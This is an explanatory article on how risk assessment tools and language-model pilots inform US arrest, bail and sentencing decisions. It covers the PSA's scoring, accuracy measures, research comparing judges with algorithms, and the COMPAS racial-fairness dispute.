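# AI recommendations on arrest, bail and sentencing, and how far judges should rely on them

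## Where in a criminal case is AI advice given, and what does it look like?

Courts in the United States and several other countries use risk assessment instruments, which are fixed procedures that use facts about a person to estimate the chance of a future event, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. American judges consult them mainly when deciding whether to release someone before trial and when sentencing. The practice is older than the current interest in AI. *A 'black box' AI system has been influencing criminal justice decisions* (Hamilton and Ugwudike, 2023) dates the British justice system's use of one such instrument, the Offender Assessment System, to 2001. Since 2025, a few courts have also begun to try language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can read a case file and write an answer. The research is overwhelmingly American, and American law differs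 from state to state, so a finding about one court may not apply to another.

### From arrest to sentence

Suppose a patrol officer in an American city finds a 24-year-old man at night beside a parked car with a broken window. He is holding a laptop bag that he says belongs to his cousin. The officer has to decide whether she has probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that he has committed a crime. She can go by what she sees, what he and any bystanders tell her, and perhaps a records check over the radio. A risk score is not relevant to this question, because it concerns what someone may do later and she has to judge what he has just done.

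Police departments use predictive software mostly before an arrest. About 38% of major US departments use or are piloting systems that forecast where crime will happen, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *United States of America* (2026), an entry in Oxford's AI Justice Atlas. Officers treat the forecasts as leads, and a forecast does not authorise an arrest.

After making an arrest, an officer writes a report and a probable cause affidavit, a sworn statement of why the arrest was justified. Axon, a police equipment company, sells Draft One, which uses AI to turn body-worn camera audio into a draft police report that the officer must review, edit and approve before submitting. Police in Lafayette (Indiana), Tampa (Florida) and Campbell (California) have adopted it. A judge in those places may therefore read a software-drafted account of an arrest before anyone has offered the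 judge any AI advice.

Usually within a day or two, the man comes before a judge or magistrate, who must choose between release on recognizance (a promise to return, with no money bail), release with conditions, cash bail, and detention. The legal question is now whether he will return to court and, where state law makes it relevant, whether he will endanger anyone in the meantime. The standard is the least restrictive conditions that give the judge reasonable assurance on those points, according to guidance from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, a national initiative that helps courts reform pretrial practice. Detention is lawful only in a narrow set of cases in which no conditions would give that assurance. The hearing is often short. Besides any risk score, the judge may hear argument from the prosecution and the defence, read the arresting officer's report and hear from victims,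 according to the initiative.

Months later, if he pleads guilty or a jury convicts him, a sentencing judge sets the punishment within the range that statute and guidelines allow. This judge usually has more to read than there was at the bail hearing, often including a probation officer's report on the man's background, which may contain a risk score. The judge also has more to consider, including the seriousness of the offence, the man's blame for it, deterrence, and the chance that he will offend again, which is the only one of these that a risk score estimates.

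### Checklists, statistical scores and language models

The simplest tool a bail judge is likely to see is a points checklist. The best-known is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which a private foundation developed in 2013 and now offers to any court. Its nine factors are the defendant's age and eight facts about the current charge, criminal record and past court attendance. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works*, the tool uses four of them to estimate the chance that a person will miss a court date, seven for the chance of any new arrest before trial, and five for the chance of an arrest for a violent offence.

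Suppose the man with the laptop bag has a charge pending from the spring, one old misdemeanor conviction and a court date he missed last year. The pending charge and the conviction raise his points on all three predictions, and the missed date raises them on the first two. His age affects the prediction of a new arrest. Age affects the prediction of a violent arrest only for people of 20 or younger whose current charge is violent, so it doesn't count in his case. The broken window and the cousin don't enter the calculation, except that somebody has to classify the current charge as violent or not.

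COMPAS, a commercial instrument used by courts in Wisconsin, Florida and California, is seen as more mysterious because its maker, Equivant, has published little about how it works. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI in judicial decisions, reports that researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS found something close to a weighted sum. The PSA's developers appear to have derived its weights in a similar way, using logistic regression, a standard method that fits a weight to each factor, and then rounding the results to whole numbers so that a clerk could add them up.

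Most of the risk instruments in use around the world appear to be old-fashioned statistical formulas, so the word "AI" is misleading. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one deployed tool built on more advanced machine learning, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board that combines the results of many decision trees. They suggest that one reason is that machine learning is most useful with rich data such as text, sound and video. A risk instrument typically uses a handful of facts, such as age, record, pending charges and employment, which may contain few complicated patterns. Simulations comparing the newer methods with the older ones have given mixed results. The opacity of the newer methods may also have put courts off.

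Unlike the PSA, a language model can process the affidavit itself, or a hundred pages of motions, and reply in prose with a summary, a legal analysis or a draft ruling, without anyone deciding beforehand which facts will count. But no one can look up how much weight a particular fact carried, as anyone can for a missed court date in the PSA's published tables.

### What the judge has on the page

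Turning facts about a person into advice for a judge takes several steps, which people who argue about "the algorithm" often treat as one. The prediction is an estimate of whether an event will happen. The risk score is the number or category that stands for that estimate. A decision framework is a local table that converts scores into advice, and the recommendation is the resulting advice, such as release with a monthly check-in. Statistics can inform the prediction and the score, but the table is a policy that local officials write.

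With the PSA, software adds up the points and converts the totals for missed court dates and new arrests into two scales from 1 to 6, where a higher number means a higher risk. It converts the points for violence into a flag that is either present or absent. To know what a 4 on either scale means, a court has to look at how often people with that score missed court or were arrested again, because a 4 does not mean a 40% chance.

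The City of New Orleans' undated *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* gives an example of the next step, a grid that turns two scores into a risk level from 1 to 5. The missed-court score runs down the side and the new-arrest score along the top. Someone with a missed-court score of 2 can be anywhere from level 1 to level 4, depending on the new-arrest score, but every filled cell for a missed-court score of 6 is level 5. A violence flag raises the person's level by one.

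The PSA's maintainers no longer want courts to use it in quite this way. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA*, guidance from about 2021, early sites had a "Decision Making Framework" that matched scores and charges to a recommended decision. In 2018 the foundation replaced it with a "Release Conditions Matrix", meant for use only after the judge has decided that release is appropriate. The matrix should match scores to levels of support and supervision. It should never recommend detention or cash bail, and should not move people up a level automatically because of a serious charge or any other preset criterion. The guidance also advises courts to avoid orange and red in the matrix, because most people in even the high-scoring cells come back to court and stay out of trouble, and alarming colours could suggest otherwise.

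Many courts had not done the same when the guidance came out, and a good number still included money bail in their tables. Because the PSA itself makes no recommendation and the advice comes from these tables, a judge could be advised to set bail for a man in one county and to release him under supervision in another, even if his scores were the same.

The judge receives a short report. Many of these courts can use the *PSA Scoring App*, which computes the scores, applies the local matrix and prepares the report. In its best-practice notes, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2022) recommends that the report also show the results for the factors, so that a judge can see whether a high score comes from, say, a pending charge or an old conviction.

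### Four measures of a prediction

Researchers most often judge these instruments by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to reoffend had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A 2021 review by Desmarais and colleagues, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS. This means that such a tool gives the reoffender the higher score in roughly two out of three pairs.

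The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. Doubling every risk estimate would leave the AUC unchanged but make the estimates badly wrong. Checking calibration would reveal the error, because in a well-calibrated tool, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk have the predicted event. Very few validation studies report calibration, which is a problem because a judge who reads "20%" will naturally take it at face value.

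The base rate is how common the event is in the whole group. It explains why the percentage of correct predictions can make a tool look better than it is. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody will reoffend is useless, even though it is right more than 95% of the time.

A false positive is a person whom the tool flags as high risk but who would not have had the predicted event. In an invented example, with numbers roughly consistent with the AUC values above, a court releases 1,000 people, of whom 100 will be arrested again before trial, a base rate of 10%. The tool flags the 200 people with the highest scores, and 40 of them are arrested again. The flagged group's risk is therefore 20%, twice the average, and if the tool estimated 20% for them, it was well calibrated. Yet 160 of the 200 are false positives, and the tool missed 60 of the 100 people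 who were arrested again.

Somebody also chose the cut-off of 200 people. A lower cut-off flags more of the people who will be arrested, but also more who will not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that data cannot settle whether a risk of 20%, 35% or 45% should be labelled "high", because that is a value judgement.

### How widely courts use the tools

As of March 2026, all 50 states used some form of risk assessment in pretrial decisions, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. The federal courts have their own instrument, the Pretrial Risk Assessment, while states and counties choose among the PSA, Virginia's and Ohio's instruments, and others. Risk assessment is also widespread at sentencing, though its use varies more. Common instruments at that stage are COMPAS and two versions of the Level of Service Inventory, which rates a person's needs, such as treatment, as well as the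 risk of reoffending. At both stages, the law allows the score to inform the judge's decision but not to replace it.

The figure of 50 states would include a state where only one county fills in a checklist, and it doesn't show how many defendants have a score in their file or how many judges look at it. Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026), in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, a study by the research organisation RAND, caution that comprehensive data on the adoption of AI in criminal justice remain limited.

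### Language models in the California courts

Language models are at a much earlier stage. The most closely watched pilot is at the Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States. In February 2026 the court began testing a tool that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made by a start-up called Learned Hand. According to a Learned Hand press release, a judge uploads the papers in a case and gets back an organised record, legal research, an analysis and a draft, with links to the source of each point. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026) reported that half a dozen civil judges had access, that the tool could imitate a judge's writing style from samples, and that judges had to review and edit any draft before adopting it. The contract, worth a little over $300,000, runs into early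 2027 and mostly concerns civil motions, such as requests to decide a case without a trial.

Accounts differ on whether judges have tested the tool on current cases. The newspaper's report in March reads as though they were doing so. In May a court spokesperson told the news organisation CalMatters that the tool was being tested only on motions that judges had already decided, and that the court was "several months, if not years" from putting such a tool into service. The contract allows tests on live cases, and the court would not say whether the parties knew of the testing. Riverside County, also in southern California, has a $10,000 agreement with the same company, and staff attorneys there in civil and probate matters use the tool mainly to draft research memos for judges. Learned Hand says it tests for bias and accuracy, but as of May it had not published any results.

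The Los Angeles court's plans for its AI tool include criminal cases. CalMatters found that the contract allows the tool to be used on two kinds of criminal motion: motions to suppress, which ask the judge to keep evidence out of the trial, and motions for relief after a conviction. Neither decides bail or an initial sentence, but both are important, and the ruling on a motion to suppress often depends on whether the judge believes the officer's account of a stop or search. Two judges also recalled a court luncheon at which colleagues discussed using the tool on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. The court's executive officer denied any such plan. A spokesperson later confirmed that the contract would allow this use but said it had not begun.

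The Michigan Supreme Court has used the same software since the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal, in both criminal and civil cases. In England and Wales, the government announced in June 2026 that it would develop AI assistants for research and case analysis in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. According to the Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, these assistants would help lawyers and court staff, and would be tested in a controlled setting first. The tool planned for judges would only help them schedule hearings.

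By the start of October 2026, Clio, a large legal software company, had announced that it was buying the start-up Learned Hand, which may soon have more money as a result. Law360's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand* calls the purchase Clio's first move into the judiciary.

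## Can a tool weigh a criminal record better than a judge?

Seven of the PSA's nine factors come from a person's record of charges, convictions, sentences and missed court dates, so the tool is mostly a fixed way of weighing a criminal record. Judges read the same record, along with everything else in front of them. Comparing the two requires knowing what the tool does with the record and how well judges predict without the tool, which is much harder to measure.

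### Scoring one man at 22 and at 23

The nine factors are age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time, earlier misdemeanor convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which maintains the tool, forbids courts to add up the points by hand because people make mistakes. The points below come from APPR's fact sheet *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means the factor doesn't count towards that prediction.

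| Fact about the person | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 | – |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | – | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
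| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 |

The totals convert to the two scales like this.

| Score on the scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for missing court | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 |
| Points for a new arrest | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–13 |

In this version of the example, the man with the laptop bag is 22 instead of 24. He has one pending charge, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date in the last two years, and no court has ever sentenced him to jail. For the risk of missing court, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date. Those 4 points happen to convert to a score of 4. For the risk of a new arrest, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. Those 7 points convert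 to a score of 5.

If he were 23 and everything else were the same, he would not get the two points for age, so his new-arrest total would drop to 5 and his score to 4. His missed-court score would still be 4, because age isn't used to calculate it.

A one-point difference in a single score can change the recommendation a judge sees. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) gives a simplified version of a table that Dane County, Wisconsin, has since replaced. For ordinary cases, the table recommended a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying anything up front, if both scores were below 5. Otherwise it recommended cash bail. It would therefore have recommended cash bail for the man at 22 and a signature bond at 23.

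The risk of a new arrest presumably falls gradually through a person's twenties, but the checklist has to treat it as dropping all at once at some age. A formula could avoid this problem by using age in months, but it would be harder for a defendant or his lawyer to check. A judge who notices that the defendant turns 23 next week can allow for it.

The step also produces odd results because the tool uses a person's age at the current arrest. A judge might release a 22-year-old who has never missed court, only for him to miss a date and be arrested on a warrant just after he turns 23. If prosecutors don't charge the missed date as a new crime, his new-arrest total rises by 1 for missing court and falls by 2 because of his age. That total is now 1 point lower than before he missed court, although his separate total for missing court has risen by 2.

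The violence flag is scored separately and takes 4 points out of a possible 7. The man has 2, for the pending charge and the conviction. A current violent charge would add 2 more, enough to raise the flag. Staff use the charge at booking unless someone later changes it, so if the officer had also booked the man for assaulting the car's owner, he would have had the flag by the time he saw a judge.

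### What the points keep and what they lose

Some of the points reflect things most people would want a judge to notice. Missing court twice within two years adds twice as many points as missing it once, and an old absence counts for less than a recent one. A violent conviction adds points on top of those given for any conviction.

A pending charge adds 3 points on the new-arrest scale, more than any other single answer, even though it hasn't been proved. A misdemeanor conviction adds only 1. The developers based the points on how strongly each fact was associated with a new arrest in past cases, not on blame, and people with a pending charge were evidently more likely to be arrested again.

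Turning a criminal record into a score loses a lot of detail. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) contains the rules staff follow, under which one misdemeanor conviction adds the same point as ten. A felony adds 1 point whether it was a large fraud or a small theft. Convictions have no time limit, so one from thirty years ago counts as much as one from last spring, and a conviction still counts if the state has since downgraded the offence. Any single sentence of 14 days or more adds 2 points, whether it was for 14 days or 14 years, but several shorter sentences add nothing, even if they total months.

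The rules on missed court dates are the harshest. A missed date counts even if the man tells staff that he was in hospital and physically unable to come, or if the court posted a summons and has no proof that he received it. There are exceptions, for example if he was in jail at the time or if the judge withdrew the warrant the same day. But someone who misses a single hearing that covers two separate cases has two failures to appear. If this had happened to the man with the laptop bag, his points for missing court would have gone from 4 to 6 and his score from 4 to 5. In the Dane County table, that would have meant cash bail even at 23.

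Staff may use only official records, never what the person says in an interview. This strictness prevents people from improving their scores by telling a better story, and two clerks with the same file should arrive at the same answer. Under the manual, someone can tell the judge that the man missed court because he was in hospital. That seems sensible, but it works only if someone does so in what may be a very short hearing, and if the judge remembers that the score already includes the missed date.

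Judges may also disregard some of the detail that the checklist leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe unflattering research on how judges combine information. Judges who set bail say that they consider the charges, the record, employment and local ties, but a 1975 study found that they appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001), a simple rule that used only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants. Dhami (2003) found much the same in the records of two British courts. A judge can take account of the hospital stay, which the checklist can't, but it is less clear whether judges routinely consider such details.

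### How often the scores are right

*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reports AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. If one person goes on to do what the tool predicts and another does not, a tool in this range gives the first person the higher score about two times in three. Results vary more for sentencing tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a 2022 review by Fazel and colleagues found AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. Among studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75, so small samples probably explain many of the extreme results. An earlier review of 68 studies in thirteen countries found average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.

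Very few of the studies in the 2022 review reported calibration. Without that information, a judge may know that one person is riskier than another but not whether the difference is big enough to justify treating them differently.

Violence is a harder case because it's rare. Some critics have argued that so few people commit a violent crime while awaiting trial that no tool can predict it reliably. Desmarais et al. reply that pretrial tools predict it much better than chance, and about as well as risk instruments in other settings. Both sides may be right. In New York City between 2008 and 2013, the police arrested 3.7% of released defendants for a violent crime before their cases ended. Even if a tool could pick out a group with three times this risk, which would be impressive, about 89% of that group would have no such arrest.

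More data and a more sophisticated method don't seem to raise the AUC by much. The New York figure comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a working paper for which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained a machine-learning model on several hundred thousand of the city's cases. The model's AUC was 0.707, within the range for the simple checklists. The outcomes and populations differ, so this isn't a fair comparison, but it suggests that much of what decides whether someone returns to court isn't in the file.

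A court also can't decide whether to rely on a tool from its AUC alone, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out. Even a tool with a very high AUC would add nothing if judges already sorted people perfectly into those above and below the average risk, while a weak tool would help a lot if judges released people at random. The court needs to know how the tool compares with the judge, but courts record only whom the judge released, not what the judge predicted.

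### The outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose that 100 people with the same record come before a court. The judge releases 80 of them, and 12 of the 80 miss a court date. That 15% rate may differ from the rate for all 100, because the judge may have jailed the other 20 for reasons that aren't in the record, such as something they said at the hearing. Nobody can find out what those 20 would have done if released. If 12 of them would also have missed court, the true rate for people with this record is 24%.

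Researchers call this the selective labels problem. "Labels" is the machine-learning word for outcomes, and in bail cases judges select who has one by deciding whom to release. The problem affects how people build these tools as well as how they test them. According to APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*, the PSA's developers gathered 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 places in the United States but could use only about half, because in the rest the person had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. The points in the table above are therefore based on people whom a judge was willing to release.

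It is also difficult to compare a tool with judges. Suppose a tool would release someone whom the judge jailed. The tool's recommendation may be right, and he would have returned to court, or the judge may have seen a reason to think he wouldn't. The data can't show which, because he was never released.

### Strict judges and lenient judges

Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this by using the fact that some judges jail more people than others. They had data on 758,027 New York City cases in which a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant. State law at the time required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, so the model was built to predict missed court dates. The paper calls these "crime" for convenience, which has confused some people who quote its results. The model used the defendant's age, current charge and record, but not race.

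Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then missed a court date. The judges may have misjudged the risk, but a judge who strongly dislikes jailing people before trial might also know the risk and accept it.

The researchers compared judges with each other. In New York, the judge who hears a case depends mainly on who is working in that courthouse that day, so strict and lenient judges should see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had ranked defendants as the model did, all the extra people they jailed would have come from the riskiest 12%. Only about a third did. The rest came from across the range of predicted risk, including people the model ranked as quite safe.

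This comparison avoids the selective labels problem because it only involves jailing more people. The lenient judges had released everyone the model could choose to jail, so the researchers knew how each person had behaved. They started with those releases, removed the people the model rated riskiest until the jailing rate matched that of the second group of judges, and counted how many missed court dates this would have prevented. The model's choices would have cut missed dates by 20.1%. The judges in the second group, who jailed just as many extra people, cut them by 9.9%.

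The comparison would make the model look better than it is if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting danger signs that aren't in the file, because the people they released would then be safer than they looked on paper. The researchers tested this by training a model only on people the lenient judges released and using it to predict how people released by stricter judges would behave. The predictions were about right, which they wouldn't have been if the lenient judges were better at spotting those signs.

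The paper's most famous figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the model decides every case and releases some of the people judges had jailed. In the published version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) report that this could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. The selective labels problem applies here too, because nobody knows what the jailed people would have done if released. The researchers assumed that they would have behaved like released people with similar records.

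They also tried the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. The estimated reduction in missed dates fell to roughly 14%, more than half its original size, and the reduction in jailing fell to roughly 18%, a little under half. Both are still large. In a separate set of felony cases from 40 large urban counties, where the model had to predict new arrests as well as missed dates, the simulated gains were somewhat smaller than in New York, at 18.8% and 24.5%.

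A local non-profit was already giving the New York judges a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist, which included whether the person had a phone and an address in the city. The model outperformed the judges even though they had this recommendation.

### Where the judges seem to go wrong

One explanation is that judges give too much weight to the current charge. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the published study, judges were most likely to release a high-risk person when the current charge was minor, such as a misdemeanor. When the charge was more serious, they tended to treat low-risk people as high-risk. The man with the laptop bag may well benefit from this, since breaking into a car is a fairly minor charge, and his open case and missed court date are better signs of whether he'll come back to court. A first-time defendant facing a serious charge could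 be worse off.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has done the most to publicise this finding. He calls it "current offense bias" in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (American Philosophical Association blog, 2023). In *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019), he says judges release high-risk people largely because of the weight they give to a minor current charge. Sunstein notes that the researchers spend only two brief sentences on the subject, so much of his account depends on that short passage.

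Giving the charge extra weight is also a mistake only where the law makes it one. In New York, the charge should have mattered only as a predictor of a missed court date. In states where judges must consider danger to the public, a judge might reasonably be more careful with someone accused of a stabbing, even at the same overall risk of a new arrest, because a second stabbing would be so much worse than a second shoplifting. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether their model did well on missed dates by releasing people who were more dangerous, and found that it didn't. At the same release rate, arrests for new violent crimes fell by 15% in the simulation, although the model had only learned to predict missed dates.

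Another explanation is that judges are inconsistent. The researchers trained a second model to predict what judges would decide, using the same recorded facts. Releasing people in the order this model suggested gave much better results than the judges' own decisions, even though the model had no information about the defendant's manner or clothes, or the judge's mood that morning. If those things helped judges to predict, the judges should have done better than the model. Whatever made them depart from their usual pattern seems, on average, to have misled them. However, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe later research that found a minority of judges who do use extra information well.

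Rambachan (2024) reanalyzed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges care about. A judge who jails few people may only have different values, so he looked for decisions that different values couldn't explain. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Because this is a minimum, some of the other 80% may make them too, but the estimate doesn't show that judges in general predict badly. He also found that results improved when a statistical rule replaced judges only in the decisions where they made systematic mistakes. When the rule replaced them in every case, whether results improved depended on how one weighed the harm of jailing people against the harm of releasing them.

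### Untrained people against COMPAS

A simpler way to compare people with tools is to give both the same facts and see which predicts better. Dressel and Farid (2018) did this with people recruited online, and their study became one of the best-known criticisms of risk instruments. Participants read a short description of a defendant, including age and criminal record, and predicted whether the person would reoffend. They did about as well as COMPAS, a result still cited against the tool. *Psychological AI*, a paper on designing algorithms around human psychology, describes the comparison as one between software with more than 130 undisclosed variables and poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

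But the researchers told participants immediately after each prediction whether they had been right, and judges don't get that help. With this feedback, someone can quickly work out roughly how many of the people reoffend and notice that, say, she's been too hard on older defendants with long records. Lin and colleagues (2020) ran similar comparisons without immediate feedback, and people did considerably worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that participants in the earlier experiment probably did well because of its design.

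A bail judge is in a much worse position to learn. She may hear months later that someone she released missed court, if the case comes back to her at all, but she never finds out that someone she jailed would have shown up. Judges therefore face the same selective labels problem as researchers, and a judge who is too strict could work for decades without seeing any evidence of it.

Another reason these experiments probably overstate human accuracy is that participants saw only a few relevant facts, in the same format for every case, with nothing to distract them. Real judges get police reports, statements from victims and whatever the lawyers choose to stress. But judges also know much more about courts and defendants than people who answer an online advertisement, and they may pick up useful information in the courtroom that a short description leaves out. The experiments are good evidence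 that feedback matters, but weaker evidence on whether COMPAS would beat an experienced judge.

### Why the New York gains don't carry over to the PSA

A research model's simulated gain doesn't show how well the checklists used in courts perform. The simulation assumed that judges would always follow the model, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that only field trials could show what would happen if judges were free to disagree.

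Their model also differed from the PSA in that it could draw on around fifty variables, and combinations of them, and learned from the city's own cases. An ordinary logistic regression on the same data also beat the judges, but the machine-learning model's gain was 25% larger. The PSA is simpler than either, and because its developers set its points using cases from across the country, it may suit some places better than others.

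The choice of formula also matters a great deal to individual defendants. When the researchers compared the riskiest 1% of defendants according to their model with the riskiest 1% according to the logistic regression, only 30.6% of the cases were on both lists, although both methods used the same data and would look respectable in a validation study. Of the defendants only the model picked out, 54.4% missed court, against 40% of those only the regression picked out. The overlap rose to 73% when the lists covered the riskiest quarter.

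There is little direct evidence on tools in use, and it is mixed. In Dane County, PSA-based recommendations alone did worse than judges without them, according to research summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. A simulation for Virginia's sentencing instrument by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) suggests that following the instrument's advice in every case would have shortened sentences and reduced the number of people incarcerated, but slightly increased reoffending.

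A county could in principle test whether its checklist beats its judges by repeating the New York comparison. It would need many cases, judges who differ in strictness, and a system that assigns cases more or less at random. The New York researchers used only groups of cases shared by at least five judges, and the average group had about 13 judges and 900 cases. Many American counties don't have that many judges.

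## Are the tools' errors shared equally between racial groups?

A tool can rank people reasonably well overall and still make more mistakes, or more harmful ones, about one racial group than another. Risk instruments don't use race as a factor, but they use facts that correlate with it. For example, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that Black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white defendants, and youth usually raises a risk score. Most of the debate over whether the results are unfair goes back to a 2016 news story about COMPAS in Broward County, Florida.

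### ProPublica's analysis

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a story by the news organisation ProPublica, began with two petty thefts. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with four juvenile misdemeanors, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter and dropped them when a woman ran after her. COMPAS scored her 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86 worth of tools. COMPAS scored him 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

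A tool like COMPAS ranks about one pair in three in the wrong order, so two people are very weak evidence, and the statistics behind the story matter more. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, matched them to court and jail records, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk", which combines the company's "medium" and "high" categories. These are the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

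| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |

COMPAS overestimated the risk of Black defendants more often than that of white defendants, and underestimated it less often. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a higher-risk score. This is a false positive rate of 45%, compared with 23% for white defendants. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

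Northpointe, as Equivant was then called, objected that a cut-off of 5 was too low. But the gap grew when the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk. According to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, Black defendants with no new arrest were three times as likely as white ones to be in the high-risk group at that cut-off.

### The company's reply

Equivant's main argument was that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Its *Response to ProPublica* objects that the story's statistics ignored the two groups' different base rates of reoffending, and maintains that the scores are equally accurate for both. ProPublica's own table supports much of this. The scores' precision, meaning the share of defendants with a higher-risk score who had a new arrest, was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. A judge could therefore read a higher-risk score in nearly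 the same way whatever the defendant's race.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) checked this with the same data. She found that people with the same score were rearrested at roughly the same rate in both groups, and that precision was similar at the disputed cut-offs, but that false positive rates at those cut-offs were unequal.

ProPublica disputed the company's claim, but one of its arguments was wrong. It wrote in its technical response that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but its own figures were 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. ProPublica had misread the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a higher score raises the odds of a new arrest. The increase was larger for white defendants, but they started from a lower base rate, so their odds were still lower.

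The same risk rating doesn't always mean the same risk for different groups. In Broward County, 61% of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, but 47.5% of women with that rating did. A judge who treated the two ratings as equivalent would have been too hard on women. The company sold a separate version for women, but the county didn't use it.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had put its data set together in a way that inflated the two-year reoffending rate to 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%. This hardly affects the false positive rates, because they are calculated only among people with no new arrest. It does affect precision, the share of people with higher-risk scores who had a new arrest. If the error rates stay the same, that share was about 52%, not the 61% that ProPublica reported. The racial gap in false positives remains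 after the correction, but higher-risk scores predicted new arrests less reliably than either side thought.

### How both could be right

The two sides calculated percentages of different groups. The company took everyone with a higher-risk score and calculated the percentage who were arrested again. ProPublica took everyone who was not arrested again and calculated the percentage who had a higher-risk score. A judge deciding what a score means will care about the company's percentage. ProPublica argued that things look very different to a defendant the tool has wrongly classified as a future criminal.

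Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ, a tool with equal precision in both groups can't also have equal false positive rates and equal miss rates. The four quantities are linked by this equation:

False positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

In an invented example, a court's tool has 60% precision and a 40% miss rate in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people will have a new arrest and the tool flags 300 of them. Since 60% of flags are correct, the tool flags 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. The other 500 people in the group won't have a new arrest, so the false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%.

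In the second group the base rate is 30%, so 300 people will have a new arrest, and the tool flags 180 of them. It flags 300 people in total, so 120 are false positives. Since 700 people in this group won't have a new arrest, the false positive rate is 120 out of 700, or about 17%. The tool works the same way in both groups, but the second has fewer people to flag correctly and therefore fewer wrong flags, which are spread over more people who won't have a new arrest.

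In the Broward data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the white base rate had also been 51%, with the same precision and miss rate, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 38% instead of 23%. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gap in false positive rates. Most of the rest comes from the lower miss rate for Black defendants, which Chouldechova says also generally goes with a higher base rate.

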